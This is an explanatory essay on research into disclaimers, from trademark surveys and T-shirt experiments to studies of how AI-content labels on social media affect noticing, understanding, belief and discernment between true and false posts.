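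The comparison is too weak to support his claim that the tag is obviously ineffective at reducing overall confusion. People were not randomly assigned to the two groups, which answered eight years apart, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The 2015 survey excluded people on mobile phones. The Supreme Court had ruled on the dispute only weeks before the 2023 survey, and news coverage may have linked the two names in some people's minds. The 95% margin of error on the overall change is about 9 points either way, so the new tag's effect could be anywhere from a 6-point drop in confusion to an 11-point rise.

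Keyes also had no control group, and both groups saw some kind of disclaimer, so the two surveys can't show how many people would have been confused without one. The new tag also names Jack Daniel's more prominently than the old one did, which may have prompted people to give that answer. Researchers could have measured the effect of each notice by randomly showing some buyers in 2023 the old tag, some the new one and some a tag with no disclaimer.

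### Making shoppers acknowledge the notice

Beebe and colleagues avoided most of these problems in two randomised experiments. Participants used their phones to view the web page of a fictional company, Nostalgia Brands, which sold a T-shirt with an old logo that the University of Notre Dame no longer uses. The researchers based the page on a real lawsuit between Pennsylvania State University and the company Vintage Brand.

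The first experiment, in September 2023, had 302 participants, and the second, in April 2024, had 498. Each group had about 100 people. Some participants saw no disclaimer, and others saw a line of fine print above the shirt: "Nostalgia Brands not affiliated with or sponsored by the University of Notre Dame." In the second experiment, one group instead saw a notice in bold capitals, highlighted in yellow: "NOTRE DAME LOGO USED WITHOUT PERMISSION."

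The remaining groups saw the fine print and then, after they had finished with the product page, a fuller statement on its own. One group had to copy the statement into a text box, and another had to tick a box confirming that they had read it.

Everyone then answered Eveready-style questions about source, affiliation and sponsorship. The researchers counted people as confused if they named Notre Dame or gave a vaguer answer such as "the university".

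| What participants saw | Confused, 2023 | Confused, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No disclaimer | 71% | 73% |
| Fine print | 29% | 28% |
| Bold notice | not tested | 36% |
| Fine print, then a box to tick | not tested | 9% |
| Fine print, then a statement to copy | 8% | 3% |

The fine print alone reduced confusion by 45 percentage points in the second experiment. Beebe and colleagues say this fits earlier research, because the remaining 28% is still more than most courts would accept. But the result differs greatly from the football jersey survey, in which a disclaimer had almost no effect. One likely reason is that Beebe and colleagues asked whether another organisation *had* approved the shirt, which the disclaimer answered, whereas Jacoby asked whether the manufacturer needed permission. The setting may also matter, since a line above a picture on a phone is hard to miss.

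Most of the confusion was about affiliation and sponsorship. Without a disclaimer, 22% thought Notre Dame itself put out the shirt, and the fine print reduced this to 5%. Among participants who passed an attention check, nobody who ticked the box or copied the statement made this mistake.

The bold notice did slightly worse than the fine print, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.24). Beebe and colleagues suspect that it did worse because it didn't describe the relationship between the university and the company. That seems likely, since the survey asked who was behind the shirt, and "Used without permission" explains only how the logo got onto it. Keyes suggests that a short disclaimer may work better than a long one, but this experiment suggests that a disclaimer shouldn't be shortened so much that it leaves out the relationship.

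These figures exclude people who failed the attention check, 35 in the first experiment and 82 in the second. Excluding people can bias a result, as in the Kraft case, so Beebe and colleagues also analysed everyone. In the second experiment, this raised confusion from 3% to 8% among those who copied the statement, but only from 9% to 10% among those given the tick box. The large improvement remains, but copying no longer looks much better than ticking.

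The experiments don't show which part of the checkbox task helped. Unlike the fine-print group, people who ticked the box saw a second, more fully worded notice with nothing else competing for their attention, and they had to respond to it. A group that saw the same statement on its own but could continue without ticking anything would have separated the effect of the forced response from that of a second, clearer notice.

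The statement was also very similar to the survey question. Participants confirmed that the shirt was not "put out by, affiliated or connected with, or approved or sponsored by" Notre Dame, and were then asked whether it was. Some may have answered correctly because they had just read the answer. This is less of a flaw in a study of online shopping than it would be elsewhere, because a shopper who ticks a box at checkout buys the product seconds later.

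Beebe and colleagues point out other limits. The task was new to participants, and shoppers who met it on every website might start ticking boxes without reading. Participants weren't spending their own money, which may have made them less careful, but they were paid to look at the page, which may have made them more careful. All of them used phones, so the results may not apply to larger screens, though about 76% of visits to American shopping sites come from phones.

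### What carries over to AI labels

The Schering footnote failed because few readers seem to have noticed it, and an AI label can fail in the same way if it appears for only a second at the start of a video or in a menu that viewers have to open. But a label that everyone sees can still fail if it doesn't answer the question viewers have. Beebe and colleagues quote a similar point from *Not Manufactured or Authorized by …* (Jacoby and Morrin, 1998), which argues that people may ignore even a prominent, repeated disclaimer if they don't think it relevant to their goals.

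The bold T-shirt notice and a process label such as "AI-generated" have a similar weakness. Someone looking at the Pentagon picture wants to know whether there was an explosion, which she has to infer from "AI-generated" but could read directly in "This explosion did not happen." In the British chatbot experiment, only the warning about the bot's purpose detectably reduced its influence. Researchers could test the two wordings on the Pentagon picture at the same size and in the same position.

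The tick box is harder to apply to AI labels. A shopper has to stop at the checkout anyway, but someone scrolling through a feed may pass hundreds of posts in an evening, and few platforms could demand a click for each labelled one. If they did, users would probably start ticking without reading much sooner than they would on a shopping site. The label in the EU's code of practice needs no click.

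A platform could still ask for a click when someone tries to share a labelled post, because deciding to share is more like deciding to buy. Researchers could randomly assign users to see only an ordinary label, to see the label again when they press "share", or to see it again and confirm that they have read it before the post goes out. Comparing the last two groups would show how much the required confirmation adds to repeating the label. The test would need to run for weeks, because an improvement on the first day might disappear once users got used to the message.

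People who see a fake also need to remember the correction for longer than the shoppers in the T-shirt experiments, who answered at once. They may vote or repeat the story days later. Green and Armstrong describe two experiments with 146 people who read health claims marked as false. Participants later remembered some of these claims as true, and repeating the warning made this mistake more common after three days. Older adults were more prone to it. A test of AI labels should therefore ask at least some participants the same questions again several days later.

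Disclaimers do nothing for people who never see them. A friend who notices the T-shirt in the street hasn't visited the web page and may be wrong about who made the shirt, which trademark lawyers call post-sale confusion. AI content has the same problem when someone reposts a screenshot and crops out the label. Beebe and colleagues add that a disclaimer doesn't prevent dilution either. It may even strengthen the association between the two names. A label that repeats a politician's name beside a fake video might have the same effect.

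## Checking whether people notice and understand the label

Most readers of the Schering drug brochure seem to have missed its footnote, whereas many people read Florida's notice about dentists and drew the wrong conclusion. A tester who measures only people's final beliefs can't distinguish these failures, and so won't know whether a label needs larger print or different words.

### From display to use

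For an AI label to correct a false belief, a platform has to show it, and the viewer has to notice it, read it, understand it, believe it and use it to judge the content. Researchers can measure each step separately. For the fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, they could do it like this:

| Step | Measure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shown | Upload AI content and record what the platform displays | Is the label on the picture, or in a menu? |
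| Noticed | Eye tracking, recall or recognition | "Was there any notice on the post?" |
| Read | Time the eyes spend on the words, or memory of the wording | "What words do you remember from it?" |
| Understood | Questions about meaning | "What does 'AI-generated' mean here?" |
| Believed | Questions about accuracy | "Do you think the label is correct?" |
| Used | Comparison with a control group | "Did this event happen?" |

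A label that works at one step may not work at the next. In the British chatbot experiment, nearly everyone remembered the badge, but it didn't make the chatbot less persuasive.

Most experiments don't test whether platforms label AI content, because the researchers attach the label themselves. Rijsbosch and colleagues tested this on 21 September 2026 by uploading 17 files from ten AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube and checking each post after 24 hours. The platforms had labelled 36 of 59 uploads (61%), ranging from 14 of 17 on Instagram to 7 of 17 on X, although 15 of the 17 files carried signals that standard tools could detect.

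The researchers also examined 500 public posts, mostly on subjects such as war, floods and elections. Only 33% of the deepfakes they identified had a label applied by the platform. Instagram and YouTube put some labels only in the post's description, which takes one or two clicks to open. An experiment that puts a clear label on every fake therefore measures the effect of labels when platforms display them, which they did not do for most deepfakes in this sample.

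### Recall and recognition

The simplest way to find out whether people noticed a label is to ask them. A recall question is open-ended, such as "Was there any notice on the post, and if so, what was it about?" A recognition question lists several notices, such as "AI-generated", "Sponsored" and "Satire", and asks which one, if any, was on the post. Recognition is easier, so people with only a vague memory of the label can answer correctly, but so can people who guess. Researchers should ask either question after the questions about the explosion, as with the other questions about AI. They should also ask the control group, to see how many people report a label that wasn't there.

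König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, checked whether people noticed an AI label, using a sample of German adults that matched the population in age, gender and education. The 774 people in the main analysis each read a short text by ChatGPT about diets, supplements or snacks. About half of them also saw this sentence directly below it: "Note: This text was written by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence." Participants rated the text and drafted a WhatsApp message to a friend about it. The researchers then asked them whether the text had mentioned who wrote it.

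Of the 383 people who had seen the note, 41.5% said yes, compared with 6.9% of the 391 who had seen no note. Subtracting the 6.9% as noise, as in a trademark survey, leaves about 35%. On a stricter measure, 135 of the 383 (35%) correctly named ChatGPT or AI as the author.

This figure may understate how many people noticed the note, because some may have seen it and forgotten it while writing the message. But someone who forgets a label within minutes is unlikely to remember it when the subject comes up a week later. Of the 569 people who wrote a usable message, only 17 mentioned AI. König and colleagues treat this as a sign that the information gets lost as people pass a text on. But the 569 include people who never saw the note. If half of the writers had seen it, up to about 6% of those who saw it mentioned AI.

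A more prominent label did far better in a Chinese experiment. In *From AI labels to trust*, Fu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) showed young adults an instructional video more than five minutes long. For half of them, the words "AI-Generated Content/Synthetic Video" stayed in the upper left corner throughout. The researchers excluded only 8 of 640 people for failing to identify which version they had watched. The long display probably helped, but the researchers also asked an easier question than König and colleagues did.

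### Why people who missed the label should stay in the results

Researchers often drop respondents who missed the label, reasoning that it can't work on someone who hasn't seen it. But those people are part of the audience. Suppose that 50% of people who see the Pentagon picture without a label believe in the explosion. A label lowers this to 30% among the 42% of viewers who notice it, and does nothing for the other 58%. Belief in the labelled group as a whole is then:

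(0.42 × 30%) + (0.58 × 50%) = 41.6%

50% − 41.6% = 8.4%

The label reduced false belief by about 8 percentage points, but researchers who drop everyone who missed it will report a reduction of 20 points. The real-world effect is smaller than 8 points if platforms don't always show the label. For example, if only 33% of deepfakes carry one, as in the sample that Rijsbosch and colleagues examined, the average reduction is about 3 points. This is only an illustration, because it combines figures from very different settings.

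Dropping people who don't notice the label also makes the two groups less alike. König and colleagues found that people with more years of education and better knowledge of nutrition were more likely to identify AI as the author. Such people may be harder to fool with or without a label. Suppose the 42% who notice the Pentagon label are sceptical, and only 40% of them would have believed in the explosion without it. If the label lowers this to 30%, its effect is 10 points on them and 4.2 points on the whole group. Comparing the noticers' 30% with the control group's 50% would still give an effect of 20 points.

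The German data contain a likely example. Participants rated their willingness to share the information on a scale from 1 to 7. Among people who saw the note, the average was 3.34 for those who identified the AI source and 3.83 for the rest, a statistically significant difference. This gap may mostly reflect what kind of person notices a note, rather than noticing it making people more reluctant to share, because the note made almost no difference overall. People who saw it averaged 3.65, compared with 3.61 in the control group, which saw no note.

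The safest main result is the effect on everyone who was randomly assigned to see the label. Researchers who also want the effect on people who noticed it can divide that result by the share who noticed. In the example with sceptical viewers, 4.2 ÷ 0.42 correctly gives 10 points. This works only if the label has no effect on people who missed it and the recall question accurately measures how many people noticed it. If 60% noticed the label but only 42% remembered it, dividing by 0.42 overstates the effect.

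Testing a label that few people notice also takes more participants. Detecting an effect of 8.4 points takes nearly six times as many people as detecting one of 20 points. König and colleagues recruited enough people to have a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the groups. But only 35% identified the source, so the note would have had to change those readers' ratings by nearly 0.6 standard deviations to produce a difference that large.

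Trust in the text was 0.14 standard deviations lower with the note, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.061). The result is therefore weak evidence that people who notice an AI label don't care about it, and much better evidence that most readers miss a single line below a text.

### Tracking people's eyes

People don't always remember accurately what they looked at, so some researchers record eye movements. In *The Cost of Transparency* (2026), Kerim, Murphy and colleagues use two common measures in experiments on advertisements. Time to first fixation is how long it takes before the eyes first rest on the label, which shows how quickly people notice it. Dwell time is how long the eyes stay there, which is closer to a measure of reading, although a person can stare at a word while thinking about something else.

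Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026), in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, recorded eye movements and electrical brain activity while 30 people looked at real and AI-generated portraits. Each portrait either had no label or was labelled "Made with AI" or "Made by a human", and some labels were false. People's eyes stopped more often but more briefly on labelled faces, and they didn't look at those faces for longer in total. The labels therefore seem to have changed how people divided their attention.

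The brain recordings help separate noticing a label from reading it. Any label, true or false, produced a stronger response than no label within about a third of a second. That could be a reaction to the presence of text, which the experiment couldn't rule out because it had no neutral notice for comparison. A later response was stronger for falsely labelled faces than for unlabelled ones, which suggests that people had read the words and compared them with the face. However, the researchers chose AI faces that online raters tended to recognise as artificial. With more convincing fakes, viewers would have less reason to doubt a false label.

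People sometimes don't read a notice even when told to. In *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), 40 people at a research campus read news articles, most of which had a notice about AI at the top. The researchers had told them to read the notice first, but six people (15%) admitted in interviews that they had missed or skipped it in at least one session. Excluding these six was reasonable in a study of how notices affect people who read them, but it means the experiment can't show how a notice affects ordinary readers.

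Readers who saw a one-line notice fixed their eyes on the page for about 19% longer than readers who saw a paragraph explaining how journalists had used AI. Prajod and colleagues think a short notice makes people wonder what the AI did, so they search the article for clues. This is plausible, but different people read the two versions and only 30 people had complete eye-tracking data, so a few slow readers in one group could account for part of the gap. The researchers also measured time on the whole page, so the figures don't show how long anyone looked at the notice.

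Most participants preferred the longer notice, but six predicted that people would skip it, as they skip cookie banners. Fifteen suggested a short notice that opens into a longer one. Anyone testing that design should measure how many people open it. Chen, Lai and colleagues (2026) used a similar label in an experiment with 60 Chinese high-school students, reported in *See, trust, and interact*. A tag identified some social media accounts as AI bots, and one group could read a further explanation by moving the cursor over the tag. Students in that group who didn't do so saw the same words as the group with the simple tag.

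### Position, duration and icons

For video, the timing of a label matters as well as its size. MediaScience, an advertising research company, showed 900 Americans a video advertisement made with AI and tested four labels against a version with none. It ran the study with the Ehrenberg-Bass Institute, a marketing research centre at Adelaide University, and MediaPET, an AI video platform that MediaScience itself developed. Marketing Dive reports how many people in each group realised that the advertisement was AI-generated:

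| Label | Realised it was AI-generated | Difference from no label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | – |
| Icon throughout | 38% | 2 points |
| Text, seconds 4 to 6 | 40% | 4 points |
| Text, first 3 seconds | 46% | 10 points |
| Text throughout | 49% | 13 points |

The trade magazine TV Technology reports that the three-second label raised awareness by 28% and the continuous one by 36%. Those are relative increases. The continuous label raised awareness by 13 percentage points, from 36% to 49%. About half of the people shown the continuous label still didn't realise that AI had made the advertisement.

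If the five groups were equal in size, each had about 180 people, and the 95% margin of error on a difference between two groups is about 10 points. The continuous label clearly did better than no label, and the three-second label probably did. The icon and the delayed text may have had no effect. We can't tell from this study whether a continuous label is better than one in the first three seconds.

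The icon was also the most popular option, with 42% of participants preferring it. Asking people which label they like is therefore a poor substitute for testing the labels. The result fits the EU's user tests, in which icons did better with a word beside the letters. Icons may do better as people learn what they mean.

MediaScience also found that none of the labels made the advertisement less effective, a convenient result for a company with an AI video business. It had less reason to want the popular icon to fail, so its finding that the icon failed is easier to trust. Neither result shows whether labels prevent deception, because the study measured awareness of AI and reactions to a brand.

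Design can also affect whether people trust the label. In a 2025 study of social media labels, Gamage and colleagues varied the labels' tone, colours, icons, position and amount of detail. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that every design in the study led participants to think AI had generated or edited the content, but that trust in the label varied with the design. Asking participants only "Was this made with AI?" would miss that difference in trust.

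### Which words change beliefs

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments on wording, two online studies with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each participant saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as misleading. One post suggested that Donald Trump had confronted police officers while they arrested him, and another that Joe Biden had converted to Buddhism. When a post had a label, it was a small banner below the image.

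Participants first rated how likely they were to share the post, like it, comment on it or look for more information. They then answered unrelated questions about their emotions or values, or solved short reasoning problems, and finally rated whether they believed the claim. This order keeps the belief question from influencing the answers about sharing, and it tests whether the label's effect lasts through a short distraction.

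The first experiment, with 3,223 participants, tested four labels against an unlabelled post. The wording came from policies and from labels already on social media. On average, a label lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations. In the second experiment, 4,356 participants took part, and those shown a label saw a process label ("generated using artificial intelligence" or "edited or digitally altered"), a harm label warning that the image "could mislead people", or both. These labels lowered belief by an average of 0.25 standard deviations.

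| Label | Experiment | Change in belief (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI-generated" | First | −0.14 | −0.24 to −0.03 |
| "False" | First | −0.23 | −0.33 to −0.12 |
| "Manipulated" | First | −0.27 | −0.37 to −0.16 |
| Altered, and could mislead | Second | −0.28 | −0.38 to −0.18 |
| AI-generated, and could mislead | Second | −0.34 | −0.44 to −0.24 |

These effects are modest. If belief ratings follow a bell curve, a typical person in the unlabelled group believed the claim more strongly than about 56% of those who saw "AI-generated" and about 63% of those who saw the strongest label.

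Combining the two kinds of wording worked best, but the combined effect was smaller than the sum of the separate effects. The published averages imply that in the second experiment the AI wording alone lowered belief by about 0.23 standard deviations and the harm wording alone by about 0.21. Together they lowered it by 0.34, compared with the 0.44 expected if the effects simply added up. This shortfall could be due to chance, but a similar one in ratings of the image's credibility is statistically significant. One explanation is that both kinds of wording lead people to the same conclusion, that they shouldn't trust the picture, so using both adds little.

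The label "AI-generated" alone barely changed intentions to share. The estimated drop was 0.04 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, and neither was statistically significant. The three labels in the first experiment that didn't mention AI all reduced willingness to share. People sometimes share posts because they are funny, and knowing that AI made a picture of a Buddhist Biden may not make it less amusing. Both experiments measured stated intentions, and people may act differently on a real platform.

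Some participants wrote that they hadn't noticed the label at first. Wittenberg and colleagues kept them in the analysis, so the results in the table are averages over people who noticed the label and people who didn't. All the labels had the same format and position, so the differences between them probably come mostly from the wording. The researchers used two simple checks to remove inattentive people before randomly assigning anyone to a label, because removing them afterwards might have made the groups less comparable. Nearly a fifth of those who agreed to take part in the first experiment failed the checks, so the sample was more attentive than the public, and the labels would probably have less effect on a real feed.

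### What people think the words mean

A label can be easy to read and still give the wrong impression. In 2023 Epstein and colleagues studied which kinds of content people associate with different terms. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that participants correctly connected "AI Generated" and "AI Manipulated" with AI content, but took "Deepfake" and "Manipulated" to mean that the content was intentionally misleading. This fits the later finding that "Manipulated" lowered belief about twice as much as "AI-generated". "Manipulated" would therefore be a poor label for an AI illustration that wasn't meant to deceive anyone.

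People may also overestimate how much the AI did. In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), Altay and Gilardi found that labeling news headlines as AI-generated lowered their perceived accuracy by 2.66 percentage points, compared with 9.33 points for labeling them false. They attribute the scepticism to readers assuming that AI had produced the whole story without human involvement. A newspaper that used AI only to check grammar could therefore lose trust because readers assume AI produced the story.

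Explaining why someone used AI can also change how people react. *Unspectacular Feed* describes research by Li and Lu in which people responded more favourably to AI-generated news images when told the images protected someone's privacy than when told they saved money.

Platforms can't always be sure that AI made a video, so some use vague labels such as "suspected AI-generated". *The paradox of AI content labeling* (Gong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on these labels, in which 760 people used simulated versions of TikTok and the Chinese video site Bilibili. An ambiguous label made people more inclined to avoid a video than a clear label or no label did. The researchers think that people find the uncertainty uncomfortable and scroll on to escape it. This may make people less likely to be misled by a fake, but it also leads them to avoid genuine videos with the same label.

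To find out how people interpret a label, researchers can show them the post again at the end of the survey and point to the label. An open question should come first, such as "In your own words, what does this label mean?" Wittenberg and colleagues asked for an interpretation like this in their second experiment. Respondents can then mark a list of statements as something the label means, something it doesn't mean, or "don't know". For "AI-generated" on the Pentagon picture, the list might be:

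1. Someone used AI to make or alter this picture.
2. The event in the picture did not happen.
3. A fact-checker has reviewed this post.
4. The person who posted it wanted to deceive people.

Only the first statement follows from the label. Few people have a reason to choose the third, so the share who do roughly measures guessing and the habit of agreeing with whatever a survey suggests. The second is the most important because it is true of this picture even though the label doesn't establish it.

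Many people probably do conclude that content labeled "AI-generated" is false. In the second experiment by Wittenberg and colleagues, participants rated "AI-generated" as more helpful than "could mislead people" for judging whether the content was true or false, although only the second wording is about deception. Their inference would be right for the Pentagon picture but wrong for an AI illustration of a real event.

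## Measuring effects on true and unlabelled content

A survey that shows people only fakes can't detect whether they take "AI-generated" to mean "false" or believe nothing they see online, because both habits lead to the right answer every time. Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments on label wording had this problem, so their data can't show whether the labels helped people judge posts better or just made them more suspicious. To find out, researchers also have to show true posts and posts without labels.

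### Discernment

Suppose people believe 70% of true posts and 50% of false ones when no post has a label. After a platform adds labels, they believe 55% of the true posts and 35% of the false ones. Belief in both fell by 15 percentage points, so people are no better at telling them apart. A survey with only false posts would show the drop in belief in false posts but miss the equal drop for true ones.

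Researchers call the ability to tell true claims from false ones discernment, as distinct from how much a person believes overall. Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured it with signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology. Its measure of discernment is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of true claims believed) − z(share of false claims believed)

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. So 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.524 and 35% becomes −0.385. In the example:

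Without labels: 0.524 − 0 = 0.524

With labels: 0.126 − (−0.385) = 0.511

Discernment has barely moved. If the labels had lowered belief only in the false posts, d′ would have risen to 0.91.

Response bias, c, measures how suspicious people are and equals minus half the sum of the same z values. A negative value means people lean towards believing claims, and a positive value means they lean towards rejecting them. In the example, c rises from −0.26 to 0.13, so the labels made people less ready to believe claims but did not change how well they told true claims from false ones.

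Subtracting the percentages would have led to the same conclusion here, since the gap between true and false posts is 20 points both times. Subtraction works less well near the ends of the scale. The gap is 8 points both between 98% and 90% and between 58% and 50%, but d′ is 0.77 for the first pair and 0.20 for the second, because convincing the last few doubters takes a bigger shift than persuading people who are undecided.

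In the formula for d′, z has no finite value for 0% or 100%, so researchers have to make a small correction for a participant who believes every true post. The formula also does not account for some posts being far more convincing than others. Höltervennhoff and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis of the share of correct answers, using a statistical model that allows for differences between posts and between people.

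A label that makes viewers more distrustful without changing d′ can still reduce their mistakes if most labelled posts are false, but it adds mistakes if most are true. Suppose that 80 of 100 labelled posts are false. With the percentages above, a typical viewer makes 46 mistakes without labels (she believes 40 false posts and rejects 6 true ones) and 37 with them. If 80 of the 100 are true, her mistakes rise from 34 to 43. Process labels belong on all AI content, including harmless illustrations, so nobody can assume that most labelled posts will be false.

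### The full design

A full test independently varies whether the claim is true, whether AI made the picture, and whether the post has a label, which gives eight kinds of post. The labelling is correct in the four where AI pictures have a label and human-made ones don't, and wrong in the rest. Mitrevska and colleagues point out that many studies can't include wrong labels of this sort, because they attach different labels to items that all come from the same source, usually a human one.

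The test also needs a control group that sees the same posts with no labels anywhere, because people who have seen several labels may assume that the platform would have labelled any other post made by AI. The mixture of posts can matter as well. Mitrevska and colleagues describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read Airbnb profiles, all written by humans. Telling readers that AI had written a profile lowered their trust only if they believed they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles.

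Höltervennhoff and colleagues worked out in advance what three different reactions to correct labels would look like. Compared with a control group, belief would change as follows:

| Post | People check every post more carefully | People check labelled posts more carefully | People read the label as "false" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim, labelled AI picture (the Pentagon explosion) | Falls | Falls | Falls |
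| True claim, labelled AI picture (an illustration of a real concert) | Rises | Rises | Falls |
| False claim, unlabelled human-made picture (an old flood posted as today's) | Falls | No change | Rises |
| True claim, unlabelled human-made picture (a news photograph of today's flood) | Rises | No change | Rises |

All three reactions lower belief in the Pentagon post, so an experiment using only such posts can't distinguish the reactions. The old flood is the most informative case for public safety, because an AI label on it would always be wrong.

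### A test with all four kinds of post

Höltervennhoff and colleagues used this design with their 1,354 American and European participants. Each participant judged about two dozen posts, divided equally among the four kinds in the table. The control group saw no labels. Another group saw "AI-Generated" in the corner of every AI picture. A mislabelling group saw some AI pictures without a label and some human-made pictures with one.

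People mostly took the label to mean "false". They correctly rejected 82.1% of false claims with AI pictures when there were no labels, and 84.9% when there were. False belief in these posts therefore fell by about a sixth, from 17.9% to 15.1%. But with labels in use, people also became less likely to believe true claims with labelled AI pictures and more likely to believe false claims with human-made pictures. Both side effects were statistically significant.

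Overall, people believed 28% of false claims with or without labels, so belief in false posts with human-made pictures must have risen roughly as much as belief in those with AI pictures fell. Belief in true claims went from 43% to 41%. Average d′ was 0.47 in the control group and 0.41 among people who saw labels, so on average the labels did not make people better at telling true from false. (The researchers calculated d′ for each person separately, so these averages differ a little from what the formula gives for the overall percentages.)

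The small benefit may partly reflect the choice of posts. Most came from fact-checking websites and many looked dubious, which would explain why the control group believed fewer than half of the true claims. People already rejected 82% of the fakes, so labels had little room to improve on that. The researchers also couldn't find enough true posts with AI pictures, so they rewrote the captions of misleading ones to make them true, and those claims may be odder than ordinary news. The comparison between groups still holds because everyone judged the same posts, but the effects could be larger or smaller in a more ordinary feed.

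Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest two explanations for the extra belief in false posts with human-made pictures. People may take a missing label as a sign that a claim is true, or they may focus so much on spotting AI that they forget about older tricks, such as cropping a photograph. Telling people what the label covers might correct the wrong inference, but it would do less for those who are distracted. An experiment could test this by telling half of the participants before they start.

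### Wrong and missing labels

In the mislabelling group, people relied on the labels whether or not they were correct. A label on a genuine photograph made its claim less believable, and labels on other posts made an unlabelled fake more believable. *It Works When It Works* (Sanderson, Tucker and Zhong, 2025) reports a similar finding for beliefs about origin. In two online experiments on political images, labels made people think humans had played less part in making an image, whether or not AI had made it.

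The correct label isn't always clear. A German experiment on labels included a picture of the climate activist Greta Thunberg with an obscene sign about Israel. The sign read "Free Palestine" in the original photograph, which someone had altered, possibly with ordinary editing software, so "misleading" would be a correct label but "AI-generated" might not be.

Höltervennhoff and colleagues asked the participants who had seen labels whether a missing label or a wrong one was worse. Of the 897 who answered, 426 (47%) thought them equally bad, 301 (34%) thought a missing label worse and 156 (17%) thought a wrong one worse. Most also agreed that users lose trust in a labelling system when they become aware of errors, even occasional ones.

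These answers are predictions that the experiment didn't test. Participants learned only at the end which pictures AI had made, so those in the mislabelling group had no reliable way to catch the errors while judging posts. To measure the loss of trust, researchers could tell a random half of the participants midway through that two labels they had seen were wrong, then check whether those people give less weight to the labels on later posts. If they do, a platform's labelling errors also reduce the benefit of its correct labels.

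### Implied authenticity

When some posts in a feed have labels, people may infer that the rest are real, which is called the implied authenticity effect. The idea comes from research on fact-checking. In 2020 Pennycook and colleagues found that warnings on some false headlines made people slightly more likely to believe headlines without warnings. The increase was about a third as large as the drop in belief in the headlines with warnings. According to Mitrevska and colleagues, the effect persists even when researchers explain the labelling policy to participants, so a help page may not solve the problem.

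Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect*, looked for the same effect with AI labels. In April 2025 they showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts in random order. Six had genuine news photographs and six had pictures made or altered with AI, such as one of the boxer Mike Tyson holding a Palestinian flag in the ring. A control group saw no labels. For everyone else, three of the six AI pictures, chosen at random, had a label reading either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". After each post, participants rated whether the event shown had taken place.

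The two labels lowered this rating by 0.27 and 0.28 standard deviations. These similar effects don't show that wording is unimportant, because the "Misleading" label also came with a sentence saying that AI had generated the media, so the comparison was effectively between an AI label with a warning and one without.

Belief in unlabelled pictures was 0.057 standard deviations higher among people who had seen labels on other pictures (95% confidence interval 0.014 to 0.100). That increase is about a fifth the size of the labels' direct effect. On a scale from 0 to 1, belief in genuine photographs rose by 0.024, which was statistically significant, and belief in unlabelled AI pictures rose by 0.011, which wasn't. Much of the effect therefore seems to have been an improvement, because people were right to believe the genuine photographs. However, the difference between 0.024 and 0.011 could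 be due to chance, and Pawelczyk and colleagues say that their sample was too small to settle the matter.

These figures allow a rough estimate of whether partial labelling does more good than harm. The "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.091 on the same scale. Suppose that a platform labels 33 of every 100 deepfakes, the share that Rijsbosch and colleagues found in their audit. If the unlabelled ones gain 0.011 each, the total change in belief is:

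(33 × −0.091) + (67 × 0.011) = −3.0 + 0.7 = −2.3

Labelling still reduces belief in fakes overall. The total is −1.7 if the average gain for all unlabelled pictures (0.019) replaces 0.011. The harm would outweigh the benefit only if the platform labelled fewer than about 11% of deepfakes, or 17% with the larger gain. This calculation assumes that the gain doesn't depend on how many posts have labels, which is doubtful because people probably infer less from a missing label when they rarely see labels. It also leaves out real photographs with false captions, which Pawelczyk and colleagues did not include. Those are the posts that gained credibility in the experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues.

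A larger study, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online*, also found that seeing labels on some posts made unlabelled content seem more authentic. In its two survey experiments, 11,044 people judged political news posts. The labels also lowered people's belief in posts with AI images and their willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

Sanderson and colleagues found little sign of implied authenticity in a follow-up study. They think labels on some AI images made later unlabelled ones seem more authentic but also made people more sceptical in general, and that these two reactions cancelled out. The result is compatible with that of Pawelczyk and colleagues, whose unlabelled AI pictures gained almost nothing. But the balance between the two reactions could easily differ on a real platform, where a user might see one label a day. Sanderson and colleagues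 also found that labels had no effect on whether people thought the images' content was true, which conflicts with the larger study.

Across these experiments, the best-supported conclusion is that labels make unlabelled human-made content slightly more credible, whether its claims are true or false. Weaker evidence suggests that they also make unlabelled fakes more credible. Labelling genuine content as well might remedy this. In research by Pennycook and colleagues, adding "Verified" to some headlines removed the extra belief in the unmarked ones, presumably because an unmarked headline no longer looked as if it had passed a check. None of the AI experiments described here tested an equivalent label such as "Human-made". Testing one would require a fourth group in the full design, in which some of the human-made pictures carry the new label.

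### When labels made false claims more credible

Nearly all the studies so far found that an AI label lowers belief in the post it is attached to or leaves it unchanged. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *Visible sources and invisible risks*, found that a label raised belief in false claims. Between March and May 2024, 433 people in China each read eight short posts about food safety or disease, written in the style of Weibo, a social network. GPT-4 wrote all the posts, basing four on articles by a Chinese fact-checking service and four on the rumours that those articles debunked. Randomly chosen posts carried a red notice at the top saying that the content "was detected as being generated by AI". Participants rated each post's credibility from 1 to 5.

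The published estimates give these average ratings, relative to a correct post with the notice:

| | Without the notice | With the notice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct post | +0.21 | 0 | −0.21 |
| False post | −0.63 | +0.09 | +0.71 |

Without the notice, people rated correct posts 0.84 points above false ones. With it, they could not tell the two apart, and rated the false posts slightly higher by a margin that was not statistically significant.

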